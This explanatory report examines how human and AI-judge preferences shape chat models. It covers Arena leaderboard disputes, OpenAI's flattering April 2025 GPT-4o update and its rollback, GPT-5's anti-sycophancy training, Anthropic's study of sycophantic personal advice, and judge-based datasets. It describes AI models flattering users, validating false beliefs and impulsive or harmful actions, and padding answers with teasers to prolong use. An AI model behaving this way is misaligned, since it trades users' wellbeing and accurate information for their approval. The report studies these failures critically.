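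How often Arena shows a model also matters. On 28 February 2025, the day after its release, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the researchers' program collected. On another day, an unreleased Google model called Enigma appeared in 52 of 152. The highest daily rate was 22 per cent for any xAI model, 18 per cent for any Meta model, and just over 3 per cent for any model from Ai2 or Reka.

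These figures are maximums, so a company with many models has more chances of a high one, but that could hardly explain a tenfold difference. LMArena attributes the difference to the extra battles it gives the best models, whoever makes them. It also gives new models extra battles, which explains part of GPT-4.5's rate. But Ai2's OLMo 2 32B was also new that March, and it appeared in only 5 of 151 battles on the day it appeared most often.

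Arena weights battles, which should keep the scores from being distorted when some models are shown more often than others. But a rarely shown model has a less certain score, and its developer collects fewer prompts.

The researchers estimated each group's share of the data from the number of battles its models had fought:

| Group | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
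| OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together | 62.8% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.8% |

LMArena criticised the last figure for leaving out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the share for all open models at 40.9 per cent. The latest version of the paper lists open-weight models separately from other open models, and the two shares add up to 38.5 per cent, so little of this disagreement remains. The concentration among four companies is harder to answer. Meta is one of the four, and its open-weight models account for part of the open share. But these are estimates of how much data each company could have received, and they do not show that any company trained on it.

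### Training on Arena data

Besides selecting among existing models, a developer can train one on the kind of material Arena attracts. Singh and colleagues tested how much this might help by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's commercial Command family. Each version was trained on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 updates of 128. The share of examples from Arena battles was zero in the first version, 30 per cent in the second and 70 per cent in the third. The rest came from Cohere's own instruction data, which included mathematics, code, instruction following and tasks in several languages.

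They then used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena, to compare the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. GPT-4o was the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Arena examples in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
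| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112 per cent" gain in the paper's summary. Most of the improvement came with the first 30 per cent. The researchers tried only these three mixtures and did not tune other settings, so they consider the gain a conservative estimate. They also suggest that large companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data as the study used.

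LMArena objects that the test used a fixed set of questions and a language model as judge, with no votes from visitors. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's, but that figure describes how the test ranks existing models. It does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data will gain as much when visitors vote as when GPT-4o judges. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* originally described the 112 per cent figure as "on the arena distribution". The abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, attributes the figure to ArenaHard and refers to Meta, Google and OpenAI only as providers.

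The flat MMLU scores are weak evidence that the model had overfitted to Arena-style prompts, though Singh and colleagues read them as a sign of it. The imitation and LIMA experiments suggested that instruction tuning adds little knowledge, so a multiple-choice test of knowledge might have stayed flat even if the model had become more helpful to everyone. A set of open-ended questions from outside Arena would have been a better check. The experiment also had no mixture containing people's conversations from another source, such as WildChat, so it can't separate the effect of Arena's particular prompts from the effect of training on ordinary requests.

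Arena's prompts repeat often enough to make old ones useful. The researchers examined 197,217 single-turn conversations between visitors and Cohere's models from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut each month's prompts by 20 per cent on average, and 7.3 per cent of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. Prompts also change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24 per cent in April 2023 to 44 per cent in January 2025. Recent data is therefore more useful than old data, even to a company that uses it only to decide how much mathematics or Russian to include in its training mixture.

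The experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data raises a model's Arena score, but it does not show how Meta trained the experimental Maverick. LMArena described the model as customized for human preference, which could mean preference tuning, instruction tuning on popular answers, or both. Meta could also have tuned several models for the site and then chosen the winner, in which case both tuning and selection contributed to its rank.

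### Models that leave the leaderboard

Arena also stops showing old models, which can affect the scores of those that remain. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 205 of the 243 public models appeared in almost no battles in March and April 2025, although LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired. These 205 included 80 per cent of commercial models and 88 or 89 per cent of open ones, a much smaller gap than the one in daily exposure.

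A retired model keeps the results of its old battles, so if visitors later ask for more code, a retired model that codes well can't benefit. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. A second simulation produced wrong rankings when some models had too few opponents in common, because the Bradley–Terry calculation needs a chain of battles linking every pair. The researchers chose the win rates and match-ups themselves, so the simulations show what could go wrong but don't measure how far Arena's actual ranking was off.

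### Surge AI's criticism of the votes

Even if LMArena had published every private score and shown every model equally often, the votes would still have been quick choices by visitors who don't have to check anything. This is Surge AI's main objection. It argues that people visit Arena for free access to the newest models and see voting as something they do in exchange, so long, decorated and flattering answers win.

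It gives two examples from Arena's data. A user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years, which would require a ten-million-fold return. One answer explained that this was impossible. The winning answer called it "a thrilling challenge" and supplied a five-year plan with invented figures for real companies. Another user asked for the five best companies to work for, and the winning answer was a neatly formatted list of false rankings. Both winning answers looked more useful, but a quick search would have shown that they contained false information.

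Surge AI has a commercial reason to make this case, because the post launches its own rival leaderboard, Antidote. Antidote's raters are specialists who judge answers to questions from their own fields and experience, and they may spend hours on a single answer. They should catch errors that Arena's visitors miss, such as links to real medical papers that are unrelated to the claims beside them. But Surge AI chooses and pays these specialists, and its site also advertises training work on one of Nvidia's models, so its ranking raises much the same question about independence as Arena's.

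The broader evidence supports only part of Surge AI's complaint. Longer and warmer answers tend to win, but emoji hardly matter, and the students who fact-checked answers agreed with most of the visitors' votes. Its two examples show that a popular answer can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens.

### What Arena requires now

LMArena changed several of its rules after these disputes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, last updated 30 April) requires a company that wants a score before its model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and to make the model publicly available within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. Such a rule would have covered the experimental Maverick, although the policy gives no method for checking that two models are the same.

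A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions and requires access for at least 30 days. It drops a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt for evaluating a public model, which could have been another way to adjust the model's style. When a company releases a model that it has tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes", a number Arena does not specify. This now applies however many variants the company tested, whereas the original promise covered only companies that had tested more than ten.

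Cohere summarises the audit's five recommendations, and Arena has fully adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives the scores of unreleased models only to their developer, who may also withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit; companies may test several if the site has room |
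| Retire the weakest 30 per cent of commercial, open-weight and open-source models alike | Arena may retire models that have a newer version or face cheaper and better rivals |
| Choose pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments for accuracy and visitors' experience |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The list of retired models dates from June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Arena still shares conversations with developers, so a company that tests a variant gets training material as well as a score. Arena defends private testing by saying that it lets visitors try new models early and influence which ones companies release. A company can still test 27 variants and release the one visitors like best, as long as the released model is the same as the one tested.

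## ChatGPT: training on users' reactions, then against flattery

OpenAI can learn which answers people like from the reactions of ChatGPT's own users, without relying on Arena. In April 2025, it gave those reactions more influence over GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and released a version so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and journalists have since added details from interviews with employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

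### The extra reward

ChatGPT's models go through instruction tuning and then reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reinforcement learning scores each answer using several reward signals: whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The model's resulting behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how it weights them.

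OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each update, it tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined new ways of using feedback and memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) with more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, including an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers.

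OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This can happen even if nobody alters the main signal. Suppose the main reward puts the correct answer about the Great Wall, A, one point ahead of the flattering answer, B, while a reward based on thumbs puts B two points ahead. If w is the thumbs reward's share of the total, then

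r = (1 − w) · r_main + w · r_thumbs

The table shows the result of putting these invented scores into the earlier formula for the best choice under a KL penalty, with a starting split of 60 to 40 and β = 0.5.

| Weight of the thumbs reward (w) | A's lead over B | Share of answer A after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 77% |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 36% |

The main reward's scores are the same in every row, but at a weight of 0.4 the model already gives the flattering answer half the time.

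OpenAI did not publish its real weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither OpenAI nor the journalists describe a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much of the change that reward caused.

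### Why the tests did not stop the launch

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
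| Expert testers | Conversations with the new model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | Reactions and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of a product and compares their behaviour with that of users who keep the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

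The A/B test could not expose a fault in the thumbs reward because OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn users' approval, and then treated their approval as evidence that the update was better. Gao and colleagues found something similar in their experiments, where the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

The expert testers could have supplied an independent check. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them that HH had seemed off to the team, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team raised the problem outside formal testing, but they differ on how specific a warning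 OpenAI had.

A few experienced people had doubts about the update, but OpenAI launched it because the numbers were favourable and the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

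Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, its standing instructions, because this was faster than replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The rollback removed the most sycophantic version and restored a model released in late March, known internally as GG, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

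OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early test for some updates and promised to announce small ones. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

### Head-to-head choices inside ChatGPT

GPT-4o's training also used user reactions other than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) described a wider shift from professional raters' judgements to signals from users in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, published in The Wall Street Journal in December 2025. People involved in training told the newspaper that OpenAI internally called one method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

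Under this method, ChatGPT showed users two slightly different answers to their question and asked which they preferred. According to a later Journal article, which Mint republished in February 2026, users made millions of these comparisons, and OpenAI used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. Each choice produced a preference pair, much as an Arena battle does. But ChatGPT's users were asking their questions in a product they already used, and both answers came from OpenAI's models. The articles do not specify whether OpenAI trained a reward model on the pairs or used a method like DPO.

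The Journal's sources said that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people used the model more. One person who worked on it called the rise in daily users a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too much on the signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI has confirmed in its own posts that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and compared answers side by side in A/B tests. The internal name, the number of comparisons and the employees' warnings come only from unnamed sources.

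### What a thumb or an A/B win leaves out

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT about a quarrel with her sister, and it drafts an angry message and assures her that she is right to send it. She clicks thumbs-up and sends the message, but regrets it a few days later. OpenAI has her thumbs-up but doesn't learn that she regretted it, because she has no reason to go back and change her rating. Training then makes similar drafts more likely.

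An experiment in *Science* gives some support to this example. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes three studies by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, with 2,405 participants. In two, people read about an invented conflict and received an answer that either validated them or did not. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Validation reduced people's willingness to apologise or repair the relationship by up to 28 per cent, yet people preferred the validating models. Platformer describes research in which people whose behaviour a chatbot had endorsed also trusted it more and said they were more likely to ask it for advice again. Such answers would therefore score well on both thumbs-up ratings and return visits.

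The experiment measured people's intentions, but not whether they later regretted their actions. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models from one week of December 2025 and found possible signs of regret in some of them. According to Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, some users seemed to have sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it. The researchers cautioned that they could not confirm from transcripts alone what happened outside the chat. They also found that severe cases of the kinds they studied were rare, at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, as Glavcom's *Штучний інтелект втрутився в особисте життя мільйонів* reports.

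Rare harm is hard to find in an A/B test, which compares averages. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 10,000 people, that would be about seven, too few to noticeably change the group's average rating even if the new model affected them badly.

A/B tests can at least follow people beyond a single click. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Often it does, but the woman in the example might also return to ask how to make peace with her sister, and that visit would count in the model's favour.

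OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is harder to turn into a training signal than immediate reactions are. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, but a user's satisfaction after three months depends on hundreds of answers and on much that has nothing to do with ChatGPT. Immediate reactions are still useful for some purposes, since OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

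### GPT-5: a reward against sycophancy

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. It had decided that changing the system prompt was easy but had a limited effect, so it trained GPT-5 against sycophancy directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, the company took conversations that resembled ordinary use, scored each of the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in training.

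In the Great Wall example with a thumbs weight of 0.5, the flattering answer led by half a point. A one-point penalty for sycophancy would put the correct answer half a point ahead and raise its share from 36 to 80 per cent, even though the user's preference for flattery would still be in the training data.

OpenAI then tested its models on a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad response. GPT-5 had two main versions, a fast one for most questions and a slower one that reasoned at length before answering.

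| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

The fast version's score was 64 per cent lower than GPT-4o's. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. The similar results from the two kinds of test are good evidence that the training carried over to ordinary use.

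But OpenAI did not report how common sycophancy had been in real conversations, so the percentages do not show how much remained. The scores in the table do not show this either, because the test used messages that might bring out sycophancy. OpenAI presents GPT-4o's 0.145 only as a score, though Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* treats it as meaning that 14.5 per cent of the model's replies were sycophantic.

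OpenAI also does not say whether it used the same scoring method in training and testing. If it did, some of the measured improvement may reflect flattery that the method does not detect. A scorer trained to detect "what a great memory for facts you have!" might miss a plain "yes" that confirms a false belief.

User reactions still had a role in GPT-5. A separate component, the router, decides which version answers each question. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include when users switch models by hand, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness.

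### Protests and the "code red"

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. The company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Someone also built a website where people could compare the two models' answers without knowing which was which. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. These volunteers reported their own scores, so the result is weak evidence about users in general. A few unlabelled answers also cannot reproduce months of conversation with a familiar model, which many of the people who complained missed.

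GPT-5 may also have reduced use of ChatGPT. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, an essay on technology companies' control over their products, quotes Hill as saying that the safer chatbot came with "a tradeoff: less usage", though she gives no figure there. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

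On 3 October, OpenAI released an update intended to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. By mid-October, Altman had said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. Users could choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly".

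Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" on Monday 1 December and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues quote his memo as calling for "better use of user signals". They interpret this as a return to one-click feedback and similar data, and report that Altman thought the company had dealt with its worst effects. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, relays another line from the memo, that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena". The memo therefore directed staff towards quick human judgements from ChatGPT's users and Arena's visitors. It does not show how OpenAI trained its next models, or whether it balanced these signals with stronger penalties for sycophancy.

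### The end of GPT-4o

In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though that could be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure was low partly because GPT-4o was hard to reach. Users had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a submenu for every new chat. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI was also retiring the model because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

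More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement. One user said a conversation with the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and a former family therapist said it made her feel understood. These accounts are a reason not to treat every warm answer as a fault. But they are hard to weigh against the harm that others report, because people can sincerely value a relationship with a chatbot whether or not it is good for them.

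Several families hold GPT-4o responsible for deaths. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI and Altman. Their lawyer alleges that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated" everything their son said. PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports that OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility. The company said he had shown risk factors for suicide long before using ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. He began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025, before the April update, so the case is not only about the version OpenAI withdrew.

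Seven other parties sued in November, and early in 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that engagement and long conversations took priority over safety in GPT-4o. A court would have to decide what part, if any, the model's training played in each case. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) mentions further legal action over ChatGPT's answers, including a family's claim about medical advice and a case brought by the state of Arkansas.

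### Teaser endings

An assistant can also prolong a conversation without flattering the user. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models at the time, to use fewer teasers in its answers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé "trop robotique"* gives OpenAI's examples in French, including the equivalents of "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". These phrases resemble the line about astronauts that would make the Great Wall answer more engaging.

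TechRadar saw such endings as a way to keep the conversation going as long as possible, and had already shown users how to suppress them with custom instructions. In its announcement, OpenAI described the change as an improvement in tone and did not explain where the habit came from. The habit could have come from rewarding continued use, since a user who replies "go on" appears more engaged, or from training on example answers that end with an offer of further help. The update shows that OpenAI was willing to reduce a habit that probably lengthened conversations, though it did not claim to have eliminated it.

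### The newest models

Independent tests suggest that later models are safer than GPT-4o. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal article of 10 October 2026, reports that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially improved. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company released an updated Sol to paying ChatGPT users on 6 August but kept the July version in some other products. Digital Trends does not say which version Transluce tested.

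OpenAI also reported that, in long simulated conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model. Failing in one response out of a hundred still matters in long conversations. The test also measures safety in a crisis rather than flattery, so a model could pass it and still always take the user's side in family arguments.

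In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a broader test, MentalHealthBench, with help from more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists in 22 countries. According to Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos*, the test checks whether an assistant gathers enough information, respects the user's ability to decide and recognises when someone needs professional help.

Gathering information was one of the weaknesses OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. An employee gave an internal document to The New York Times, which reported on it in November 2026. According to the document, about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, and nearly half of those were about conflicts with other people. Infobae reports that, according to the document, ChatGPT could stir up users' emotions, began analysing problems before it had enough context, and gave firm answers to questions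 that nobody can answer, such as whether a partner's love will return. OpenAI has not published the document, and the reports do not establish which versions of ChatGPT it covers. It is still a reason for caution about the better scores, because a confident answer based on one side of a quarrel can do harm without obvious flattery.

Clinicians still report problems with chatbots. In an April 2026 American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, reported by Hindustan Times, 68 per cent said patients felt validated by chatbots and 36 per cent said patients had become dependent on one. The survey did not compare models, and psychologists mostly see people who already have difficulties.

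### Anthropic's study of personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a more detailed account of where sycophancy occurs in the company's own product. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A program identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another automatic check tested for sycophancy by judging whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

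It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations. The rate was 38 per cent for spirituality and 25 per cent for relationships. In conversations about relationships, Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Because relationship questions were common, they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, about 1,100 in this sample.

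Anthropic points to pushback as one cause. People challenged Claude in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. If pushback had the same effect in every area, its higher frequency would raise the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations by only about half a percentage point. Unless pushback has a much larger effect in those conversations, most of the gap must have another cause, such as the one-sided accounts that Anthropic also mentions.

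To train its next models, Anthropic wrote artificial relationship problems that reproduced these patterns, including users who criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each problem, and a separate copy of Claude graded them on how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. The grade did not depend on the user's immediate approval.

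Anthropic then gave the new models part of a real conversation in which an earlier Claude model had been sycophantic, and had them continue it as if they had written the earlier replies. The test is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It also improved in other areas of personal advice. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts elsewhere in the conversation.

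This result is not directly comparable with the 69 and 75 per cent falls that OpenAI measured for GPT-5, because OpenAI sampled ordinary conversations and Anthropic chose ones in which its older models had already failed. If some of those failures were Opus 4.6's own, that choice would favour Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not claim to know how much the new relationship data contributed, because it also changed much else between the two models and had no version of Opus 4.7 without that data.

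Anthropic used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differently from how OpenAI used them in its April update. When users rate one of Claude's answers this way, they share the conversation with Anthropic, which used these shared conversations for its test. To protect privacy, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade the conversations, and its researchers checked only a few of the grades by hand.

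## AI judges in place of voters

Most developers of open models now make preference data with an LLM judge, because they rarely have millions of users to vote on answers. Several models answer the same prompt, the judge scores the answers, and a program pairs the best answer with a worse one. Anthropic uses a variation of this method in which one copy of Claude grades another's answers.

### UltraFeedback: four answers to every prompt

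Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built an early large dataset of this kind, *UltraFeedback*. They took 63,967 prompts from six existing collections, including ShareGPT, FLAN and TruthfulQA. For each prompt, a program drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca to GPT-4. The pool contained several sizes of the same model family so that a given style would appear in both good and bad answers.

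GPT-4 then read each prompt with all four answers and scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: following the instruction, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. It had a written description of what each score meant and had to give its reasons. The table illustrates this with invented scores for the Great Wall question.

| Answer | Instruction | Truth | Honesty | Help | Mean |
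|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct paragraph with the Wall's width and the Moon's distance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| "No, far too narrow." | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| "Astronauts disagree about this." | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| "Yes, and what a great memory for facts you have!" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Under the usual rule for DPO, the paragraph becomes the chosen answer and the program draws the rejected answer at random from the other three. The pair trains the model to correct the user if the rejected answer is the flattering one, and to write more if it is "No, far too narrow".

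Cui and colleagues used the scores, along with some human preference data, to train a reward model, which they then used to tune a 13-billion-parameter chat model. The model's average win rate against OpenAI's older models rose from 53 to 70 per cent. Because GPT-4 was again the judge, the researchers also asked three students to judge 266 comparisons. The tuned model won 64 per cent of these according to the students and 67 per cent according to GPT-4. These averages are close partly because larger disagreements cancelled out. The students put the model's win rate at 46 per cent on one set of prompts, where GPT-4 put it at 61, and at 68 per cent on another, where GPT-4 put it at 57.

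### How Tülu 3 adapted the recipe

Ai2 used the same procedure for Tülu 3, after tuning it on the instruction mixture already described. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 updated the pool of models, had GPT-4o score the same four aspects, and paired the answer that had the highest average score with a random lower-scoring one. It also included answers from Tülu 3's own instruction-tuned version. Pairs with these answers gave better results than pairs written entirely by other models, probably because they compare the model's own answers with alternatives. The final sets had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion one.

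Adding prompts improved performance more than adding pairs from the same prompts, which did not help. Ai2 expanded about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs to 383,000 by pairing each prompt's four answers in more ways, and average performance barely changed. OpenAI had found a similar limit when it extracted up to 36 pairs from one labeller's ranking.

The answer an AI judge prefers can still break explicit instructions in the prompt. Ai2 made more than 66,000 preference pairs for prompts with exact constraints, such as a word limit, and used a program to test whether the answer GPT-4o had rated best in each pair obeyed them. Only about 26,000 did, so roughly 60 per cent of the chosen answers broke at least one constraint. Ai2 still used unchecked pairs in the final set, because adding the checked ones improved constraint-following by only one point and slightly lowered the average over all tests.

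Ai2 built another 19,890 pairs without a judge. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, and Ai2 used the answer to the rewritten prompt as the rejected answer to the original.

### Arena Learning: training on lost battles

UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 collect their pairs once. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Arena Learning*, repeated the process as the model improved, by simulating Arena with a judge in place of the visitors. Their group, from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, gave a base model with 7 billion parameters some initial training on 10,000 ShareGPT conversations. They then split 276,000 other prompts into nine parts and used three in each of three rounds:

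1. The model and three stronger opponents, such as Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, answered the first part. Llama 3 70B scored each pair of answers in both orders. Where the model lost, the winner's answer became an example for instruction tuning.
2. The updated model fought the same opponents on the second part, and the winning and losing answers became preference pairs for DPO.
3. Battles on the third part supplied pairs for a reward model, which the researchers used for reinforcement learning.

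The next round started from the resulting model. To measure progress, the researchers built WizardArena, a fixed set of 2,000 prompts on which Llama 3 70B judges battles between models.

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardArena (Elo scale) | 871 | 1214 | 1246 | 1274 |
| ArenaHard | 5.2 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| MMLU | 54.4 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 65.7 |

The same judge selected the training data and gave the WizardArena scores, so the first row could partly reflect the model learning that judge's preferences. The gains on MMLU, which has fixed correct answers, are harder to explain that way. But much of the improvement may have come from copying larger models, as Alpaca did. In a test of the first stage, training on 10,000 randomly selected examples raised the WizardArena score from 871 to 1072, while training on 10,000 selected through battles raised it to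 1108, so the judge's selection accounted for only 36 of the 237 points gained.

Luo and colleagues estimate that a million simulated battles on WizardArena take nine days on 16 processors, about 40 times faster than collecting a million votes on Arena. WizardArena ranked existing models in almost the same order as Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but it exaggerated the gaps between them. GPT-4o led an early Mistral model by 257 points on Arena and 501 on WizardArena, which correspond to winning 81 and 95 per cent of battles.

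### AutoEval: Arena predicts its own votes

Arena itself adopted automatic judging on 30 July 2026, when it introduced AutoEval. AutoEval scores a new model in under an hour, before visitors have cast enough votes to score it. Its judge is a reward model trained on millions of past Arena votes. Arena says this judge predicts people's choices 8 to 10 per cent more accurately than judges such as GPT-5.

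AutoEval takes real prompts from recent battles, each with another model's answer. The new model answers the same prompts, and the reward model scores both answers. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a fraction of a vote. Arena adds these fractional votes to the human votes on other models and calculates the leaderboard as usual. It labels the new model's score "AutoEval" and updates it as people vote.

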